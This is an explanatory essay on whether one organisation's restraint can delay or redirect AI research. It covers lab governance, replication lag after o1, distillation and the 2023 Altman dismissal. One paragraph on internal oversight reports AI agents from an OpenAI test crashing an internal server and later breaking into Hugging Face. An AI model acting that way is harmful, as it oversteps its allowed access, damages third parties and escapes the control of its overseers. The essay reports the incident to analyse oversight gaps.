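# Whether one organisation's decisions can slow or redirect widely pursued AI research

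## What does it mean to slow or redirect a research direction?

An AI research direction is a family of techniques or questions that several groups work on at the same time. One example is training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to reason step by step. Companies, universities and state laboratories in many countries pursue most of these directions, so the effect on the field is uncertain when one organisation stops, postpones or changes its own work. Boards have dismissed chief executives, researchers have resigned over safety, and companies have held back finished models. Whether such decisions affect when researchers reach a result, or which results they reach at all, depends largely on what other groups do next.

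In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for the few laboratories building the most capable AI systems to slow down. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, agreed with him, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither man proposed that his own company simply stop.

### Delay, redirection and relocation

Suppose three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are each trying to build a model that can plan chemistry experiments. If nothing interfered, Alder would succeed in month 12, Birch in month 15 and Cedar in month 24. In month 6, Alder's board cancels the project.

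Alder never produces the result. Birch produces it in month 15, three months later than the world would otherwise have had it. Those three months are the delay, which is how much later a result first arrives anywhere because of the decision. The work has also relocated, because it stopped at one organisation and continues at another. If Alder's researchers move to Birch and help it finish in month 13, the delay shrinks to one month. But Birch may have relied on Alder's published methods, and without them it might need until month 20, a delay of eight months.

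Redirecting a field means changing what it works on, whether or not its speed changes. Alder's decision would redirect the field if it convinced all three laboratories that the approach is a mistake and they spent the following years on chemical simulation instead.

In symbols, let T be the month in which a given laboratory would finish without the decision, and T′ the month in which it finishes with it. Then

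delay = (smallest T′ among all laboratories) − (smallest T among all laboratories).

The formula uses Alder's timetable only because Alder was first. If Cedar had cancelled instead, the delay would have been zero, no matter how painful the decision was for Cedar.

A slowdown is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave an example in an August 2026 podcast for Lawfare. His group's plan would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, until 2040. The plan assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, so the delay would be ten years. But Kokotajlo himself expects it before 2030, and by his forecast the same plan would delay it by more than ten years.

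People who talk about "slowing down AI" often mean several of these things at once. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes general reductions in speed, shifts of effort from riskier work to other work, and halts to particular kinds of work until someone can show that the work is safe. The first is delay and the second is redirection. A halt could be delay if the work later resumes, redirection if it never does, or relocation if only some laboratories observe the halt.

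### Who can stop what

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive. At the two best-known frontier companies, another body has power over the board. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the equity when the structure took effect in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

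The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee with more direct power. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee may halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this but found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to help oversee the company. It also complained that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board. The Foundation has since appointed a second such director, the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

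NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing to mean that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

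Formal powers can fail in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff brought him back within five days, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Delaying a release is also a smaller step than delaying research, because a laboratory can keep using an unreleased model internally and training the next one.

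The chief executive and senior research managers ordinarily decide whether to start, pause or resume a large training run. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation work as a model named Astra approached what the company classes as a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that more visible actions, such as firing an executive or resigning publicly, have no effect on this decision unless the board answers to something other than the share price.

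Many decisions are made at even lower levels of an organisation. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents from the tests later broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee had heard of the earlier warnings. A board can halt only work it knows about, and the people running this experiment had several chances to stop it first.

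Funders and suppliers can refuse money or computing power, but the effect depends on timing. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by thezvi's reading of its IPO filing, so investors who turned against the company now would not stop its work soon. Its suppliers may have more leverage. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which is also a rival AI developer, and at least $110 billion with Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Such commitments also give Anthropic strong reasons not to pause its own work. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) put its total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year.

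Staff can refuse to do the work, or leave. Those who leave often take their skills to another laboratory, and this is as true in safety research as in any other area. All seven founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to products, and announced his move to Anthropic the same month.

### How AI research spreads in 2026

Very few organisations can carry out the largest training runs. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on computing to train and run its models, three times its 2024 spending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In February 2025, Amodei counted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies able to train frontier models, with Meta and xAI as possible members of the group and the Chinese company DeepSeek as a likely new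 one. In September 2026, the commentator Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that just two American companies dominated the frontier, and he doubted that the others would catch up.

What those companies learn spreads to others. Researchers change employers and publish papers, and some developers release open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. A laboratory can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also keeps falling. In the same interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei put the fall at roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train could be matched two years later for about $60 million, which many more organisations could afford.

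Few groups can reach the next level of AI capability first, but many work just below it. When a leading company decides not to pursue a line of research, it removes one of those few groups. The same decision removes only one group among hundreds if the technique is already published or runs on modest hardware. How long the others take to catch up varies by technique and has to be measured.

### Would it happen anyway?

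Amodei made the argument from inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calling stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that powerful AI is simple to create because it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, because the economic and military rewards are enormous and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement.

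Restraint therefore mainly changes who does the work, perhaps for the worse. In a new version of its safety policy, issued that February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. The company accordingly turned some of its earlier unilateral promises into recommendations for the whole industry, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

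This argument suits a company that wants to keep building, which is a reason to examine it closely but doesn't refute it. Its weak point is the word "nearly", because a rival that finishes nearly as fast still finishes later, and the dispute is over how much later. Amodei has also made two concessions that are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of his claim. He thinks denying chips to authoritarian states could hold them back for a few years, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader speeds up everyone else, a leader that holds back should slow them at least a little.

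In a December 2022 essay, Katja Grace argues that the world leaves many valuable technologies undeveloped or pursues them far more slowly than it could. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue the genetic modification of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and they have signed no agreement with each other. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody is trying to hold them back. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". She also suspects that people treat any pressure above zero as irresistible, and so dismiss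 any delay that cannot last forever.

This suggests that if a single laboratory leaves a gap, its rivals may be slower to fill it than they appear. The penicillin case fits this well. But penicillin research in 1930 did not have an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as AI does, and most of Grace's other examples involve regulators, laws or norms that bound a whole field. Those examples show that people can decline a technology, but they are weaker evidence that one organisation can make others decline it.

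Her second line of attack concerns the rivals' motives. The argument from inevitability treats their behaviour as fixed, whereas Grace models it as a choice that depends on the danger. In her simplest game two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Now add a probability *p* that any building at all leads to disaster, which costs both players 10. The first player's expected results are:

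| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player builds** | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| **Player holds back** | −10 | 0 |

When *p* is below 0.45, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the game is an ordinary arms race. Above 0.9, holding back is always better. Between those values, including Grace's example of *p* = 0.5, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold once both expect it. Grace acknowledges that the numbers are invented, but the model does show that "they will build it anyway" is partly a claim about what rivals believe, and beliefs can change. People who think the danger is low, or expect to avoid it by being careful, will still see an arms race.

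A third group accepts much of the argument about rivals but concludes that the decisions that count are joint ones. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. The project holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can postpone it, according to Axios' *First look*. In an open letter reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of the frontier companies took a related position. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

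Few people hold this view without qualification. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to make international coordination a top priority, but he also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei has moved towards the joint view but still believes that good practice at one company can spread to its competitors, which he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) divides the task into three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. The second needs the whole industry, and the third needs governments worldwide. Anthropic also acted alone in November, when it postponed a training run.

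Joint action is also difficult because the necessary parties may refuse. Alberto reported in September that President Trump had rejected a slowdown and that Xi Jinping had called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", though the White House has since arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Kokotajlo now regrets that in his group's scenario almost nothing important happens before the two countries reach a deal. He thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already adopted a good version of the rules at home. Similarly, a company that lets evaluators in before any law requires it may make other companies more likely to agree to do the same.

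## How quickly do other laboratories reproduce a new technique?

Scientists who work separately often reach the same result. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both devised a telephone. Ogburn and Thomas thought this happened because inventions combine things that already exist, so once there were steam engines and boats, somebody was going to build a steamboat.

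Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that scientists normally make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries seem to have a single discoverer only because the others gave up when they saw that someone had published first. He thought a great scientist makes many discoveries that several lesser scientists would have made between them. If he was right, losing one laboratory would usually delay a result rather than prevent it.

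One organisation's decisions could still change the date of a discovery by a lot. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries that were made independently more than once. In about a fifth of cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart.

Historians also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), Thomas Kuhn examined a dozen people whom historians credit with discovering that energy is conserved. They had worked on different problems, and hardly any two of them had said the same thing. They look like co-discoverers to people who already know the finished law. "Reproduction" is similarly ambiguous in AI, where it can mean anything from a first working imitation to a model that equals the original on every test.

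One laboratory's withdrawal has little effect if several others are converging on the same technique independently, but it causes a longer delay if they are waiting for that laboratory to show that the technique works. The history of reasoning models includes some of both patterns, so a list of multiple discoveries doesn't show how a withdrawal would affect the other laboratories.

### Reasoning models before and after o1

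A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

Most of the techniques behind reasoning models were public years before any company sold one. In January 2022, Google researchers led by Jason Wei reported that large models solved more arithmetic problems when the prompt included worked examples. Two months later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published *STaR* (2022), a way of training a model on its own reasoning. The model writes a solution to each problem, and the researchers discard those that end in a wrong answer. Where the model failed, they give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. They then train the model on the remaining solutions and repeat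 the process. A model with 6 billion parameters, trained this way, did about as well on a test of common sense as a model 30 times larger.

One weakness of STaR is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Researchers at OpenAI addressed this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). They had people judge each step of mathematical solutions and trained a second model to make the same judgements. A language model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the second model picked the one it rated highest. Its choice was correct for 78% of a sample of competition problems, which beat a checker trained only on final answers. OpenAI released the 800,000 human judgements, so other laboratories could use them.

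There were other hints. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, mentions OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs. It adds that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing power while they answer. Press reports in November 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q* had already prompted speculation along the same lines.

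OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each, while its ordinary model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much computing power in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Its estimates for other tests were also around ten times. These figures are rough, partly because o1 also uses more computing power each time it answers, but a tenfold saving in pretraining explains why every competitor wanted the technique.

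OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained o1. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and its graphs showed accuracy rising with more training and more time to think. It released a few complete examples of o1's reasoning, but ordinary users saw only a summary. OpenAI's list of credits names 21 "foundational" research contributors and 47 "core" ones, so perhaps a few dozen people knew the method in detail. Four of the 21 had co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and a fifth was Wei, who had since moved from Google.

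Rivals still learned from the release that the approach worked at scale and roughly how well, which made it much less risky to spend heavily on it. They quickly followed with their own models.

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
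| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Ten weeks is very little time to do this work from scratch, so DeepSeek and Alibaba had probably begun some of it before September. In February 2024, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1.

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described the method that OpenAI had withheld. The team trained an existing language model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarding it for correct final answers and for using the required format. The model had no human examples of reasoning to copy, yet its score on the same mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began to write longer solutions and check its own work. DeepSeek then added a small set of curated examples and further rounds of training to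 make the reasoning readable. The finished model scored 79.8%, about level with o1.

The team also reported two methods that had not worked well enough at scale, though outsiders had often guessed that o1 relied on one or the other. One rewarded individual steps, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* would suggest, and the other searched through branching trees of possible solutions. So competitors had to rediscover which published ideas deserved a large training run, and some of the most prominent did not. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its Kimi k1.5 model on the same day as R1, and it also used neither method. The two companies seem to have arrived at the simpler approach independently, but both already knew that o1 existed.

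How long other laboratories took to reproduce o1 depends on what counts as a reproduction. The first imitation appeared after ten weeks, and a model that matched o1 in mathematics appeared, with a published method, after a little over four months. On a broader set of tests, Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of the announcement, although the company released no such model until February.

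These intervals measure replication lag from the day OpenAI announced its result. OpenAI's lead was longer, because it must have finished o1 some time before announcing it. Nobody knows how long the others would have taken if OpenAI had never released o1. The published research suggests that somebody would have developed a similar model anyway, but the rush of models ten weeks to six months after September 2024 suggests that the announcement made it happen sooner.

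### How far behind are the followers?

Most current measurements compare whole models, which combine many techniques, rather than single techniques such as reasoning. They show how far the best open-weight model trails the best model of any kind. Open-weight models are convenient for this comparison because anyone can test them.

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Averaging raw test scores would be misleading, since some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. The index instead treats each test as having a difficulty and a slope, meaning how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. In symbols,

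expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *s* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known results at once. On the resulting scale, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

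In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by about three months on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model until OpenAI released the o1 series.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier had not been clearly ahead of that model. To decide this, Epoch refitted the index many times on resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. When Epoch instead required the model's own best estimate to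 be higher, the gap grew to six months. That two-month difference is larger than the change from three months to four, so the change isn't good evidence that the followers are falling behind.

Other measurements differ on the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras, each with its own tests, and find that open-weight models caught up with the first leading model of each era about twice as fast as in the one before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which in their view opened the current era of AI agents, kept its lead over open-weight models for only 4.8 months. However, three eras are few, and their firm chose its tests partly by taste. Its analysts also preferred working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on the firm's tests.

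Kimi K3's estimated lag behind the American frontier depends heavily on the measure. Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, and the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag on two indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, and about five months behind on Epoch's index.

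These gaps are all backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if both sides progress at the same speed. The blogger scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index and Moonshot's were gaining 13.8. At those rates, an eight-point gap is less than four months looking backward and seven months looking forward. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and its rival Z.ai would each need between eight and nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of about six and a half months to more than twelve.

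The forward-looking gap is the better one for estimating delay, because delay depends on when the next laboratory will have the technique. It is also the less certain of the two gaps, because it is a forecast.

Unreleased models make the true gap larger still. Epoch AI can score only models that enough outsiders have tested, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers train harder for the latter. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a separate Epoch estimate that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, and adds about two months to account for unreleased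 American models.

This hidden part of the gap is not new, and companies may now be holding models back for less time than they once did. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release in March 2023.

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. The four models came out within about nine weeks of each other. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152.

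In November 2026 Amodei put the usual distance between American frontier companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six months to a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He had a reason to stress how short the leads are, because he was explaining why a six-week delay at Anthropic was a sacrifice. But his figures for China are no shorter than most others. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the Chinese lag at six and a half months.

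### How techniques spread

The blogger sriramk asked researchers at frontier laboratories why the leading companies stay so close to one another. He suggests that the companies compete intensely, draw on the same ideas and have similar amounts of money and computing power. He compares AI to the four-minute mile, which no one had run until Roger Bannister did in 1954. Five more runners managed it within two years.

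People often compare the laboratories that followed o1 to the runners who broke the four-minute mile after Roger Bannister. John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days later, but he had been running within about two seconds of four minutes since 1952. He may have needed Bannister's example, or he may have been about to break four minutes anyway. It is just as hard to tell whether the laboratories needed o1's example or would soon have got there without it.

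Techniques spread most openly through papers, which frontier companies use as much as anyone. DeepSeek helped OpenAI and Google as well as smaller groups when it published its method. People also spread knowledge when they change employers or gossip with friends at other companies.

A follower can also save money by waiting. Laboratories buy specialised datasets and reinforcement learning environments from outside suppliers, who often sell the same products to more customers at much lower prices a few months later. ChinaTalk calls this and the other benefits of coming second "drafting", after the way cyclists ride behind one another to avoid the wind.

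Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed way to reproduce another laboratory's work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, and attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September it said Alibaba had run a campaign involving 151 million exchanges. American security agencies warned about the practice the same month. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

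ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute thinks distillation removes about six and a half months of that lead, which would explain why the observed gap is only about half as large. The estimate relies on sparse evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models, so its agreement with the observed gap is not a strong reason to trust it.

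American companies are trying to prevent distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. But a model that edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer has to let the customer see what it does. A competitor can still copy those actions without knowing the reasoning behind them, and Chinese laboratories are closest to American ones in agentic programming.

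### What slows copying down

Some techniques are hard to copy even from a full description. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published sources alone. The successful laboratories had all been in touch with people who had already built the laser and knew things they had not thought to write down.

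Software is easier to copy than a laser because a program runs the same way on any suitable machine. But a large training run still involves many decisions that are never described in a paper, such as which data to discard and which early signs of trouble to ignore. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if published methods were enough.

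Computing power is probably the biggest obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Epoch AI's essay, laboratories like these two probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage by copying.

One reason is that a company gets only limited benefit from other firms' research. The essay cites an economic study that found a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. Market value is an indirect measure, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that other firms' ideas can replace ten times the computing power.

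Copying a technique also takes time, even when a laboratory knows exactly what to do. A new training run might last three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Working out which parts of the original mattered takes even longer.

Large companies also read the papers of small ones and hire their researchers, so this exchange of knowledge narrows the gap less than it would if only the followers benefited. Epoch thinks distillation does favour the followers, and may let them reach a given level of ability with several times less computing power. But distilled models lose ability as they get smaller. The smallest version of R1 scored 29% on the mathematics exam where the original scored 80%. Followers also can't distil a model that its developer refuses to release, and they probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

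Epoch gives an example from biology of how far a small group can get. In late 2020, Google DeepMind revealed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier methods. Outsiders knew the general design, but DeepMind had not published the exact architecture or training details. A team of academics built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, and published it on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's own paper. The team took about seven months and, by Epoch's rough estimate, used half as much computing power as DeepMind. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

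The academics had therefore recovered much, but not all, of the advance without the missing details. A somewhat less accurate system would have been good enough for many uses. Withholding the paper would have delayed the technique's spread by months, though it might have preserved a competitive edge for longer.

Epoch's argument is about laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' resources. It is no reason to think that Google would struggle to reproduce a technique from OpenAI, or that OpenAI would struggle to reproduce one from Anthropic, since all three can afford the experiments and the final training run. When one of them drops a line of work, the others are the most likely to finish it first, so the gap of a few months between them is a better guide to the delay than the longer gap between them and Chinese laboratories.

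The longer gap matters if all the leading American companies slow down together, but the gap might change if they did. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the American ones so closely. Part of their speed comes from learning from American models, and they would lose some of it if the American companies stopped producing new ones.

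## Did dismissing Sam Altman change OpenAI's research?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, ten months before the company released o1. Altman returned within five days and the research carried on. For most of those days, though, nobody knew whether the staff would stay or take their work to another company.

### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., then governed all of the company's activities, including those of the for-profit subsidiary that took investors' money. A majority of the nonprofit's directors could remove any other director without notice. The independent directors, who did not work for the company, held no equity in it, as OpenAI (2023) noted when announcing the dismissal.

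Three of the board's six members that autumn worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

On Friday 17 November, the other four directors removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Three senior researchers also resigned that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company remained committed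 to Murati and her team, and that its contract with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need".

OpenAI's executives pressed the directors to reverse the decision. They warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath that Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever also recalled that over the weekend Anthropic's leaders discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. The talks were extremely brief and ended when Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

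On Sunday 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced their letter, in which they wrote that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. Nearly 500 people had signed when the letter first appeared, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually did. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

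Late on Tuesday, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

### The directors' reasons

The fullest account of Altman's dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury heard from four people who had taken part in the events of 2023.

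Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal, only a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley described the same problems and added that senior managers had complained to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The Standard reported that when a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always".

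Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left for unrelated reasons.

Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. Another OpenAI official, Joshua Achiam, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings.

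One complaint did involve safety. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever raised the same episode in his memo, but he had heard about it from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place. Even here, the complaint was that Altman had misled people about a procedure. None of the four gave slowing or stopping a line of research as a reason for the dismissal.

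The court never ruled on whether Altman had lied. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman did, but their beliefs explain why they dismissed him.

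### The Q* letter

A different explanation for the dismissal appeared the day after the agreement. Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board shortly before the dismissal about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that a project called Q* had solved primary-school mathematics problems. According to *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023), the sources also said the letter had revived tensions over how fast Altman was commercialising the technology. One source added that Murati had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff.

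If the letter was decisive, the directors were trying to restrain the kind of research that later produced o1, but the people who know most about the decision have said otherwise. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that in May 2024 Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, concluded that the decision arose from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

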